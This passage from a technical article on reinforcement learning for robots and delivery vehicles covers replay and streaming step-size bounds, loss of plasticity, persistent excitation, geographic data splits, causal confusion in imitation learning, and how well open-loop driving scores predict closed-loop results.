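| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
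| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

Removing replay lowered the score by at least 61% in every game. Removing the target network lowered it by between 17% and 72%, and Seaquest was the only game where this did more harm than removing replay. These results come from one network design, measured when it performed best. Newer designs can sometimes work without either.

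### Oversized steps from single samples

An on-board computer may not have enough memory to store a million images. Streaming RL needs no buffer, because it learns from each new sample as it arrives and then discards it. The earliest RL algorithms worked this way, with tables or simple linear models. With deep networks, the same approach often learns nothing or diverges, a failure that Elsayed and colleagues call the stream barrier. In their experiments, a classic streaming method diverged even with a step size of 10⁻¹¹.

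A single noisy sample can do so much damage because nothing else in the batch dilutes it. If its TD error happens to be large where the gradient is also large, one update can spoil predictions that took hours to learn. Streaming methods often add to the risk by keeping an eligibility trace, a fading sum of past gradients that lets a reward adjust the predictions for the steps that led to it:

z ← γλz + ∇v(s)

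w ← w + αδz

Here v(s) is the predicted value of state s, ∇v(s) is its gradient, w now stands for all the weights, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the trace z fades. When successive gradients are similar, they add up in z and the updates grow.

Elsayed and colleagues limit the step by asking how much of the error it would remove. If δ₊ is the TD error on the same sample after the update, the fraction removed is ξ = (δ − δ₊)/δ. A value above 1 means that the update has overshot and the error has changed sign. Calculating δ₊ for several trial steps would cost extra passes through the network, so they use a cheap bound instead:

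α_used = min( α, 1/(κ·δ̄·‖z‖₁) ), with δ̄ = max(|δ|, 1)

The starting step size α can be as large as 1. The norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the trace, so a long or steep trace shortens the step. The term δ̄ shortens it further when the error exceeds 1 and otherwise has no effect. The safety factor κ must be greater than 1 and is typically 2 for the value network and 3 for the policy.

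The bound comes from treating the network as linear over one small update, which gives

ξ ≈ α·zᵀ(∇v(s) − γ∇v(s′))

If s and s′ are similar, each entry in the brackets should be at most 1 in size, so ξ is at most α‖z‖₁. With κ = 2, the update then removes no more than half of the error. This reasoning can fail when the scene changes abruptly, for example as the vehicle comes out of an underpass. Even then, the formula guarantees that the absolute changes to all the weights add up to at most 1/κ.

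When κ = 2 and the trace has ‖z‖₁ = 50, an error of 0.5 gives a step size of 0.01 and changes the weights by 0.25 in total. An error of 20 cuts the step size to 0.0005 and changes the weights by 0.5. With a fixed step size of 0.01, the same error would have changed them by 10.

The bound is in fixed units, so rewards and sensor readings must stay on a steady scale. Elsayed and colleagues divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread and standardise every sensor reading with a running mean and variance. They also start with most weights at zero, typically 90% in each layer, so that learning about one situation interferes less with others.

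With these measures, their streaming method for continuous control learnt stably on simulated walking tasks, with the same settings throughout. They compared it with two widely used methods: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains on a batch of fresh experience and then discards it, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses a replay buffer. The streaming method learnt faster than PPO on three of four standard tasks and outperformed both methods on a simulated dog. In runs of 20 million steps it kept improving, while PPO got worse over time on every task. At least in simulation, then, streaming does not have to waste data, contrary to common belief.

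The bound only ever shortens a step. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, choose the desired change in the prediction first and then solve for the step size. To close a fraction η of the TD error, the simplest version uses

α = η/‖∇v(s)‖²

Where the gradient is small, the step becomes longer, so the prediction still moves by about ηδ. The idea comes from a 1967 rule for adaptive filters. Sharifnassab and colleagues report that their methods often match batch and replay methods. For the policy network, they set the typical size of a change instead of a strict maximum, so an unusually good or bad outcome can still alter the robot's behaviour a lot in one step.

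### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn even when no single step is too large, a problem called loss of plasticity. Unlike in catastrophic forgetting, the network may keep its old skills but fail to acquire new ones. In its second year, the delivery vehicle's network might still handle summer streets well but need far longer to learn to handle snow than a new network would.

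*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) reviews several known causes. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. If a unit's input drifts below zero for every scene, its gradient is zero too, and ordinary training can't reactivate it. Weights also tend to grow during training, which can make the loss so steep in some directions that only tiny steps are stable.

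Rosseau and colleagues argue that all of these causes can make training change the network's outputs quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let λ_max and λ_min be the rates of response in the fastest and slowest directions. A stable step size is at most about 1/λ_max, so each step can remove only about λ_min/λ_max of the error in the slowest direction. If λ_max is 100 times λ_min, that is 1% per step. Their optimiser, AdamO, discourages each layer from stretching some signals much more than others. It matched or outperformed earlier remedies, but on benchmarks built to cause plasticity loss, so the results don't show how often a working robot would need it.

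A team can test for the problem directly. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, add random offsets to a network's current outputs, train the network briefly to reproduce the altered outputs, and record

plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

A plastic network removes most of the loss in the allotted steps. Running the test on a copy leaves the working network untouched.

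Layer normalisation is the simplest remedy. For each input, it replaces the value aᵢ that enters unit i by

(aᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance over all the units in that layer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. However much the inputs drift, the normalised values keep a mean of zero, so an input can't push the whole layer below zero at once. A single unit can still die.

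Continual backpropagation goes further and replaces units. It scores each unit by a running average of how active the unit is and how large its outgoing weights are. Every so often, it gives one of the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit does not affect the outputs at first. It does not replace new units for a set number of steps, because they need time to become useful.

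### When good control hides how the machine responds

Stable training on a healthy network can still go wrong if the data carry too little information, and a good controller can cause exactly that. Let x be the vehicle's sideways distance from its planned line in centimetres, and u the steering correction. Suppose that the true behaviour from one step to the next is

x′ = 1.2x + u

Without steering, a deviation grows by 20% per step. The controller u = −0.7x turns this into x′ = 0.5x, so every deviation halves.

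Now an algorithm fits x′ = ax + bu to this log to learn the vehicle's behaviour. In every row u equals −0.7x, so the log determines only that a − 0.7b = 0.5. The true values a = 1.2 and b = 1 satisfy that equation, but so do a = 0.64 and b = 0.2, so a false model with those values fits the log exactly as well as the true one. Neither a longer log nor gusts of wind would help, because u would still equal −0.7x.

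The steering is weak according to the false model, so a controller designed to remove any deviation in one step would use u = −3.2x, since 0.64 − 0.2 × 3.2 = 0. On the real vehicle this gives x′ = 1.2x − 3.2x = −2x. A deviation of 1 centimetre becomes 2 centimetres on the other side, and after six steps it reaches 64 centimetres.

Control engineers call this a lack of persistent excitation. They studied it in adaptive controllers, which keep re-estimating numbers such as a and b while they run. Some of these controllers worked smoothly for a long time, oscillated violently and then settled down again. Brian Anderson analysed this "bursting" in 1985. While the machine runs quietly, small errors move the estimates along the line a − 0.7b = 0.5, and the data don't correct this drift. Eventually the controller becomes unstable. The oscillations then provide the missing information. Under u =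 −3.2x, the log gives a second equation, a − 3.2b = −2, and solving it with the first gives b = 1 and a = 1.2. Control recovers, the data become uninformative again, and the drift restarts.

Discounting old data makes bursts more likely. If each step multiplies the weight of earlier data by 0.99, an informative episode keeps only 0.004% of its weight after 1,000 steps.

The classic remedy is a small, known random signal d added to the steering. With u = −0.7x + d, the true vehicle follows x′ = 0.5x + d, whereas the false model predicts x′ = 0.5x + 0.2d. After n steps the standard error of b is roughly

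(spread of the outside disturbances) / (spread of d × √n)

With disturbances of 1 centimetre and a test signal of half a centimetre, 400 steps reduce the standard error of the estimate to 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish a value of 1 from 0.2. The noise that Zhang and colleagues add to demonstrations also makes the log more informative. If even small wobbles are unacceptable, the algorithm can stop updating while the data are uninformative, or keep older, more varied data in a buffer.

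In deep RL, exploration noise plays much the same role as d. PPO usually draws each action from a normal distribution around the network's output, with a standard deviation σ that tends to shrink as the policy improves. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues proved in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that, under mild conditions, the gradients grow at least in proportion to 1/σ and the steepest curvature of the loss grows at least in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls to a tenth of its earlier value, a step size that was safe before may be a hundred times too large.

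They then re-examined Slippery Ant, a well-known test in which the friction under a simulated four-legged robot changes every 2 million steps. Earlier work had found that standard PPO's performance collapses, that a penalty on large weights prevents this, and that adding continual backpropagation gives the best results. Grieco and colleagues recorded σ in 100 runs of each method and found that the successful methods had also kept σ from collapsing. Standard PPO did as well as PPO with the weight penalty once they made its σ follow the same course. When they switched off the noise and ran the final policies as a deployed robot would, continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower than either.

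Step size seems to be only part of the explanation. Reducing PPO's learning rate in line with σ² prevented the collapse, but the reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the other methods. The robot still failed to adapt, perhaps because its actions had become too uniform to reveal the new friction.

Grieco and colleagues also locked a joint of a simulated Franka arm that had already learnt to reach for targets. Resetting σ to its initial value let the policy relearn the task within 100 training iterations. On a real arm, the retrained policy averaged 0.045 (maximum 0.1) over 50 target points, while policies trained without the reset averaged about −0.01. They tested only one trained policy per method, so the very small p-values reflect differences between target points, not between training runs. All the training took place in simulation, where large random movements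 are harmless.

### A simulated quadruped that relearns to walk

Until September 2026, it was unclear whether bounded steps and the plasticity remedies let a robot adapt from a raw stream. That month, *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, by Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues at Yale, tested several combinations on a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal C, which PPO had already trained to walk to a goal. The robot first spent 500,000 steps in familiar conditions while its network kept learning from single samples. Then one thing changed abruptly, and learning continued for another 1.5 million steps.

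In one scenario, the back left leg stopped responding to commands. In another, the area containing the goals moved by 3 metres. In the third, the floor became slippery, with published friction coefficients of 0.3 before the change and −1.8 after it. A negative coefficient is physically impossible, because friction would then push a sliding foot forwards. The −1.8 may be a misprint, or the simulator may have treated it differently. The result shows adaptation to a different floor, but we can't tell how slippery that floor was.

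Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused learning and measured the success rate over 50 attempts. The table gives the best and average success rates after the change, as percentages averaged over five runs. "Adaptive" means the bounded steps also use a separate scale for each weight, as the optimiser Adam does.

| Method | Broken leg: best / average | Shifted goal: best / average | Slippery floor: best / average |
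|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming, Adam | 18.8 / 8.0 | 10.8 / 2.6 | 3.2 / 0.3 |
| Streaming, bounded steps | 93.6 / 64.4 | 80.8 / 30.6 | 42.0 / 11.3 |
| Streaming, adaptive bounded steps | 96.8 / 74.7 | 65.6 / 18.1 | 36.8 / 9.7 |
| The same with continual backpropagation | 92.0 / 69.7 | 60.4 / 24.6 | 34.4 / 14.7 |
| The same with layer normalisation | 86.4 / 53.8 | 84.8 / 43.6 | 67.6 / 27.8 |
| PPO in batches | 41.2 / 11.1 | 6.0 / 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.0 |
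| PPO in batches, without the familiar period | 49.2 / 16.3 | 8.8 / 1.4 | 4.0 / 0.2 |

Without further learning, the original policy succeeded in 6.0% of attempts with the broken leg and in none in the other two scenarios. The advertised gain of "up to 90%" is in percentage points, from 6.0% to 96.8%.

The best scores overstate how well every method performed, since each is the highest of 150 noisy measurements. A policy with a constant success rate of 60% would, by chance, score about 78% in the best of 150 tests with 50 attempts each. The averages avoid this bias, and bounded steps still have a much higher average. However, the averages include the early period when the robot was failing, so they understate how well it walked by the end.

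Different remedies helped with different changes. Layer normalisation gave the best results for the shifted goal and the slippery floor but the worst of the four bounded variants for the broken leg. Continual backpropagation recovered first after the goal moved, though it had lost the most performance in the familiar period. Replacing units helps a network adapt faster but makes the robot perform worse while conditions stay the same.

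With the broken leg, the success rate under plain bounded steps changed by an average of 12 percentage points from one measurement to the next, compared with 7 for the adaptive version. Each measurement used only 50 attempts, so chance alone would produce changes of roughly 7 points, and the adaptive version may have been quite steady.

Adam's poor results may not be due to the optimiser alone. The Adam version also learnt without eligibility traces, and the researchers had tuned it to survive the familiar period, which favours small steps. The same compromise applied to PPO, which did somewhat better when it skipped that period and used a higher learning rate.

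Robot arms and hands were harder. The settings from the quadruped made every method diverge quickly, so Vitchutripop and colleagues had to retune them at length. When the goal of a cube-pushing task moved by 15 centimetres, the version with layer normalisation rose from 0% to a best of 78.4%, but all the methods then declined to about 20%. On a task where a humanoid with impaired joints had to carry a box from one table to another, it improved from 8% to a best of roughly 24% (the published text and table differ slightly), with an average of 12.2%.

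The study therefore supports streaming adaptation well in simulated walking but only weakly in manipulation. At 50 steps per second, 1.5 million steps would take a real robot more than eight hours, and with a dead leg it would keep falling during that time. The simulator also supplied an exact reward and reset the robot to a standing position after each attempt. Vitchutripop and colleagues did not test whether the robot could still walk normally if someone repaired the leg.

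### Gradual change and noisy sensors

The quadruped's world changed abruptly, as in most tests of plasticity. Many real changes are slower, and Liu and Mou (2026) argue in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that the usual tests exaggerate the loss of plasticity. In one experiment, a small network memorised random labels for images of handwritten digits, and each new task assigned new random labels. When the labels switched abruptly, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When Liu and Mou blended each set of labels into the next in 50 small stages, accuracy stayed close to 100%. Blending in only two stages helped but did not prevent the decline.

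Their explanation treats the loss as a landscape and the trained weights as a point at the bottom of a valley. If the valley moves a little, the point is still inside it, and training moves the point to the new bottom. An abrupt change can leave the point in a different, much worse valley. Liu and Mou prove that training can follow the moving valley if each change is small enough. The proof assumes that a change only shifts and stretches the landscape slightly, so the new lowest point is always as good as the old one. Snow that hides the kerb may break this assumption, because there may be no weights that do as well as before.

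In the label experiment, the blend passes through a halfway stage in which every label is equally likely, and training on these neutral targets might itself loosen what the network has memorised. However, mixing a growing share of new examples with the old ones has no neutral stage, and it also worked well in the text tasks.

None of these tests involved a robot, but they suggest a further use for replay. When conditions change suddenly, the share of new experience in a full buffer rises steadily from zero to one as new frames replace old ones. The buffer thus makes an abrupt change gradual for the network, much as Liu and Mou do by design. This slows a vehicle's response to a heavy parcel, but it may help preserve the network's plasticity. A broken leg or a new camera could cause more loss of plasticity than tyre wear, which is already gradual and should cause little.

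Sensor noise also changes which remedies help most. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC on three simulated walking and running tasks while adding random noise to the observations or the actions. They compared plain SAC with versions that used layer normalisation, reset all the networks every 200,000 steps and relearnt from the replay buffer, or did both. Resets helped most under observation noise, and their advantage grew with the noise. Combining them with layer normalisation gave worse results than resets alone at every level of observation noise. None of the remedies helped on the easiest task, where noise even seemed to keep the network plastic.

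The worst failure came from plain SAC on a running quadruped with strong observation noise, where the predicted values grew out of control and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that in noisy settings, keeping value learning stable matters more than preventing gradual loss of plasticity. Their evidence comes mainly from that one task, since values stayed under control on the equally noisy humanoid task, where all four versions had similarly poor final results. Still, the uncontrolled growth in values ruined training, while plasticity loss alone tended to cause a slow decline that a team would have time to notice.

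Runaway values are also much easier to detect. If the reward is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, excluding any exploration bonus the method adds. A team can log the largest predicted value in each batch and stop training when it passes that limit. Resets are harder to use on a working robot, because another policy must drive it while the new network relearns. For the delivery vehicle, that means training on a computer at the depot while a frozen policy drives on the street.

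## Splitting the data and testing the policy

The delivery team has to test a new policy before it drives among pedestrians. If the data were i.i.d., the team could set aside a random tenth of the log and measure how well the policy predicts the operators' commands there. With a real log, that score can be far too optimistic, and even an accurate score can be a poor predictor of how the vehicle will drive.

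### Near-copies in the test set

When the team holds back a random 10% of its frames for testing, 99% of those test frames have at least one direct neighbour in the training set. The neighbour was taken five centimetres away on the same street, so a network can answer correctly by remembering it. A split is leaky when the training data contain such clues to the test answers.

Keeping each recording whole prevents neighbouring frames from being split between the training and test sets, but near-copies can still end up in both if a vehicle drives down the same street twice. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on online mapping, in which a model draws the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around a car from its current sensor data. They studied two public datasets, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore and Argoverse 2 from six American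 cities. Both keep recordings whole, but the cars repeatedly drove the same streets.

Lilja and colleagues split the data again along geographic boundaries, with a similar mix of neighbourhoods on each side, and retrained the models. The table shows how MapTRv2, a leading model, scored using only cameras. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many predicted lines lie within 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres of the real ones.

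| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test samples within 5 m of a training sample, original split | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| The same, geographic split | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Score, original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Score, new streets in the same cities | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Score, new cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

One model trained on the original split drew a side road that no camera could see. Extra training frames also helped mainly with memorising. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 points on the geographic split.

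The models' ranking stayed largely the same, so a leaky test can still show which of two models is better. It is much less reliable for predicting performance on a new street, and it can mislead engineers about design details. For example, training MapTRv2 to estimate depth had seemed useful on nuScenes but brought no significant gain on the geographic split.

Leakage does not inflate every score. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) trained DrivoR, a camera-based driving planner, with and without recordings from Pittsburgh, and tested both versions there. The version trained without the Pittsburgh recordings scored 42.7, and the version trained with them scored 39.0. A similar comparison with two simulated towns gave 61.2 and 61.0. Perhaps a planner needs only the rough course of the road, which the current images show, whereas a mapping model must place each line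 precisely. A team can't tell in advance how much its score depends on testing in places that are also in the training data, so it should try a geographic split at least once.

### Matching the split to the claim

The general rule is to hold out whole units of whatever will be new in use. Suppose the delivery team's 2,000 drives cover 40 streets in two towns, over one year, with five vehicles. The team trains the same pedestrian detector six times, with a different split each time. The miss rates below are invented for illustration:

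| Held out for testing | Pedestrians missed | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | 1% | Performance on moments almost identical to the training data |
| Whole drives | 3% | Another drive on the same streets in the same year |
| One vehicle | 4% | A sixth vehicle of the same type, with its own camera mounting and scratches |
| The last two months | 5% | The next two months, if conditions keep changing at a similar pace |
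| Whole streets | 6% | A new street in the same towns |
| One town | 11% | A new town |

All six figures could be correct. A manager can use the 3% to predict how the detector will do on tomorrow's usual rounds, but should expect something closer to 11% when opening in a third town.

A date split has to hold out the latest dates. If the team held out random days, it would test the network on Wednesday's roadworks after training it on the same roadworks from Tuesday and Thursday. The team can also split by both town and date. To estimate performance in a new town next winter, it could train on one town's drives up to October and test on the other town's drives from November onwards.

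The number of held-out units limits the precision of the test result. Two hundred held-out drives can give a usable error bar, but one held-out town is a single example even if it has a million frames. Lilja and colleagues recommend rotating the held-out cities and averaging the results, though with two towns this still gives only two examples. A company that sells robot arms to factories should likewise hold out whole sites.

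If the team also uses held-out data to choose between models or set thresholds, it needs a separate set for that purpose, split by the same rule. Otherwise the final test set gradually becomes part of training.

### Why accurate predictions can go with bad driving

These splits are enough for a pedestrian detector, but a policy's output changes what the camera records next. Open-loop testing compares a policy's predictions with a fixed recording, so a bad prediction doesn't affect later observations. Closed-loop testing carries out the policy's actions, in a simulator or on a real machine, and the next observation depends on them.

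The traditional open-loop measure for driving is average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and recorded positions over the next few seconds:

ADE = (1/T)·Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

Here ŷₜ is the predicted position at step t, yₜ is the recorded one and T is the number of steps. The measure does not depend on whether errors cancel out. A policy that always points the vehicle one degree towards the kerb has the same error on a recording as one that points it one degree left and right in turn. On the street, at 1.5 metres per second, the first policy brings the vehicle about half a metre closer to the kerb in 20 seconds, while the second keeps it near the middle.

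The measure also penalises reasonable alternatives. Suppose half the operators pass a bollard one metre to the left and half one metre to the right. A policy that always goes left has an average error of one metre at the bollard. A policy that drives straight into it has the same average error, or a lower one if the measure squares the distances.

The recording also contains only situations that the human driver reached, so testing on it does not show compounding error. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) measured the difference at junctions in the AlpaSim simulator. When a model called garage planned from positions on the human's drive, its plans left a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2–3% of frames. When garage drove by itself, its plans left the corridor in 12% of frames.

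### Policies that copy their last action

A policy can also score well on recordings by learning a rule that is useless for driving. Suppose the delivery vehicle's steering commands have a correlation time of 5 seconds, like the detector errors in the earlier example. At 10 commands per second, neighbouring commands then have a correlation of 0.98. If the network receives the previous command as an input, it can predict the next one as 0.98 times the previous one and explain 0.98², or 96%, of the variance without using the camera images. That leaves only 4% to explain with the images, which are much harder to learn to use.

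Once the policy drives, the previous command it receives is its own, whereas in the log that command came from an operator who was watching the street. A network that has learnt only the copying rule multiplies its last command by 0.98 at every step, so its steering command halves every 3.4 seconds whatever the camera shows.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, called this kind of error causal misidentification, and it is now usually known as causal confusion. The policy relies on an input that accompanies the expert's action without being a reason for it. In their best-known example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the light predicts braking in the recordings almost perfectly, by braking when the light is on. When it drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no reason to start. Covering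 the dashboard makes the predictions worse and the driving better.

A network can infer the previous action from several past images, even if that action is not among its inputs. Speed alone can be enough. Suppose the delivery vehicle waits 30 seconds at a crossing, and the operator pulls away in only one of the 300 frames. A policy that stays put whenever its speed is zero is right in 99.7% of those frames, but it never crosses the road. Codevilla and colleagues described this failure in 2019 and called it the inertia problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) sums up the faulty rule as "a stopped car stays stopped".

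A geographic split does not expose a policy that has learned to repeat the last command, because operators on new streets also tend to repeat theirs. This shortcut remains just as accurate when a team adds more demonstrations of the same kind. The team can look for it by comparing the policy with a rule that always repeats the last command, and by calculating the error separately for frames in which the operator's command changes. A closed-loop test checks for it more directly.

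In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. They trained a small network to predict a car's path from its current motion alone. Adding the car's motion over the previous two seconds raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 out of 100, but lowered the closed-loop score with reacting traffic from 51 to 38.

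Several remedies weaken the shortcut:

- DAgger adds expert labels from situations where the policy's last action is often wrong, so copying it no longer works.
- de Haan and colleagues trained one policy that could work with many different subsets of its inputs, then tried them out in the environment to find which inputs to trust. They validated this only in simplified settings.
- *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets the previous action specifically, and needs no access to the environment during training.
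- Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. Seo and colleagues instead added a penalty for leaked information about past actions. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) reviews both methods.

According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, nobody has shown that a fix for one form of the problem also works for another. The paper also describes a form that no amount of data removes. Some robots learn a correction to add to a fixed base policy's action, and the training target is the operator's action minus the base action. If the correction network also receives the base action as an input, it can reproduce part of the target exactly by copying that input with the sign reversed.

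Most VLAs avoid the issue by using only the current observation. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, explains that long histories take a lot of compute to process and that policies trained on them can pick up cues that do not cause the correct action. But some tasks require memory, as in the case of the Waymo car that lost sight of a police officer. A kitchen robot must likewise remember which cupboards it has already searched.

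Recent VLAs give the policy its history in different ways, some of which make it easier to copy past actions. MemER, which the survey describes, has a separate high-level model select a few key frames, so the policy can recall events from minutes earlier without receiving a dense record of its latest movements. *ReMem-VLA* (2026) carries a compact memory from frame to frame and trains it partly by predicting past observations, which helps it keep details of the scene. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) risks more copying by feeding a summary of the robot's past actions back to the policy, to help it tell apart stages of a task that look the same.

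*SimpleMemVLA* (2026) gives the model the video itself. A minute of history takes up only about 5,600 of the 262,000 tokens (units of input) the model can accept. The model set new records on four memory benchmarks and matched the best memoryless VLAs on general tasks. A policy that mostly copied its last action would probably have done worse on the general tasks, so the result is encouraging. But the evidence is indirect, because benchmark scores don't measure which part of the history the policy used.

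### How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop results

Dauner and colleagues found that a planner can do better on one kind of score while doing worse on the other. In the table, IDM is the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written rule for following the car ahead, and PDM-Open is their small prediction network, which also takes the centre line of the route as input. PDM-Closed simulates 15 variations of the IDM rule at each step and picks the best.

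| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, traffic reacts | Closed-loop, traffic replays the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| Recorded human drive | 100 | 80 | 94 |

PDM-Hybrid shows that the open-loop score had little to do with driving. It uses a learned network to adjust only the part of PDM-Closed's plan that is more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller never uses. These adjustments doubled the open-loop score without changing the driving.

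Researchers responded with open-loop scores that check what a plan would lead to. NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, takes a four-second plan made from one recorded moment, moves the car along it and calculates

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12

NC stands for no at-fault collisions and DAC for staying on the drivable area. A serious failure in either brings the score to zero. TTC measures the time left before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress. Other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the policy does not observe the scene again after its first look. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes the first version as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based measures.

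A second version adds a limited test of recovery. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) rendered camera views in advance from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. The policy plans again from these views, and the score gives the most weight to views closest to where its first plan would have ended. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Displacement error had almost no correlation with those results. The planners received exact positions and maps instead of images, so the comparison did not include perception errors.

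Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for camera-based models with their scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. For eight models, the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score. With so few models, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.5 and 0.98. Among the five models with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation was only 0.6, so the NAVSIM score separates weak models from strong ones better than it ranks the strong ones.

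Progress scores predicted closed-loop results better (0.83) than collision-avoidance scores did (0.45). SafeDrive had the best safety scores of the eight models but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's caution, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving and NAVSIM has no equivalent penalty.

For displacement error, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven models, but the seven pairs of values in their table give −0.14. Both correlations are weak, since a good error measure should have a correlation near −1. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), who present another driving simulator in *WorldOcc*, treat it as established that displacement error and open-loop collision rates correlate poorly with closed-loop results.

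| Study | Open-loop measure | Closed-loop test | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Simulation-based score, one stage | nuPlan | 83 | 0.83 |
| Cao and colleagues | The same, two stages | nuPlan | 83 | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive | 8 | 0.90 (ranks) |
| Wang and colleagues | Displacement error | Bench2Drive | 7 | −0.36 as published, −0.14 recalculated (ranks) |

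A model can score well without driving well, even if the two are highly correlated across existing models. Löwens and colleagues removed DrivoR's cameras and gave it stored memories from earlier drives near the same spot. It had information about the road layout, its own motion and the navigation command, but none about the traffic around it. It still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. The car's starting speed and acceleration often reveal that the human driver was already braking, and it is usually safe to continue the same motion for four seconds.

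On Bench2Drive, where each route starts from a standstill and lasts much longer, the version without cameras completed 9.5% of routes, compared with 30.5% with cameras. But closed-loop tests are not always demanding. On 87 mostly simple scenarios in HUGSIM, another simulator, the version without cameras scored 32.2, close to the 36.4 with cameras.

Gao and colleagues tested only turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, the plans of four leading models succeeded in 86–95% of turns. In closed loop, the same models passed 9–68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Most failures did not involve another vehicle. In one test, rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction made the garage model fail 3 of 17 turns that it otherwise passed.

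Error bars on closed-loop results also need to account for runs that share a scene. The best model passed 68% of turns on HUGSIM, which provided 99 turns with eight starting positions each. Treating these 792 runs as independent would give a 95% interval of about 65% to 71%. But the turns come from only 21 scenes, and when Gao and colleagues resampled whole scenes, the interval was 51% to 83%.

### The case for testing on recordings

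Open-loop tests remain useful because they take little computing time and use real sensor data. A team can run thousands of recorded moments in parallel and get the same result every time. A closed-loop test has to run each drive step by step and usually has to render new camera images. Wang and colleagues note that CARLA tests take hours per model and that the driving score varies by about 5 points between runs of the same model. *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time per step to 0.04–0.06 seconds by predicting the network's internal representation of the next scene instead of an image, but such a simulator cannot test how the network interprets new images.

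Prediction error may also be a better guide within one family of models. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models of one design at Waymo, in many sizes, on 447,000 hours of human driving. As they increased the training compute C, the open-loop loss fell steadily, and the number of failed closed-loop scenarios followed

η(C) = a·Cᵇ + K

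with b negative and K a number of failures that more compute would not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found little connection because they compared models that differed in architecture, size and training objective all at once.

Their definition of failure probably strengthened the connection. A scenario failed if the policy caused a collision, but also if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the closed-loop test partly measured imitation. They also adjusted the models to be about equally assertive. The result supports using prediction loss to choose between sizes of one model. It gives less support for using it to choose between two designs, especially if only one uses past actions.

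### What a simulator can get wrong

Closed-loop results depend on how the simulator makes other road users behave. The simplest method is to replay their recorded movements, as AlpaSim does. A simulated car can then cut in front of another without making it brake. *NAVSIM* (2024) found that its benchmark score agreed about equally well with closed-loop results in nuPlan whether or not other traffic reacted. That comparison covered a few types of planner in ordinary traffic, so reactions may still matter when a policy cuts in or hesitates.

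Simulators with reacting traffic need a model of how people drive. nuPlan uses IDM, which sets each car's acceleration to

dv/dt = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

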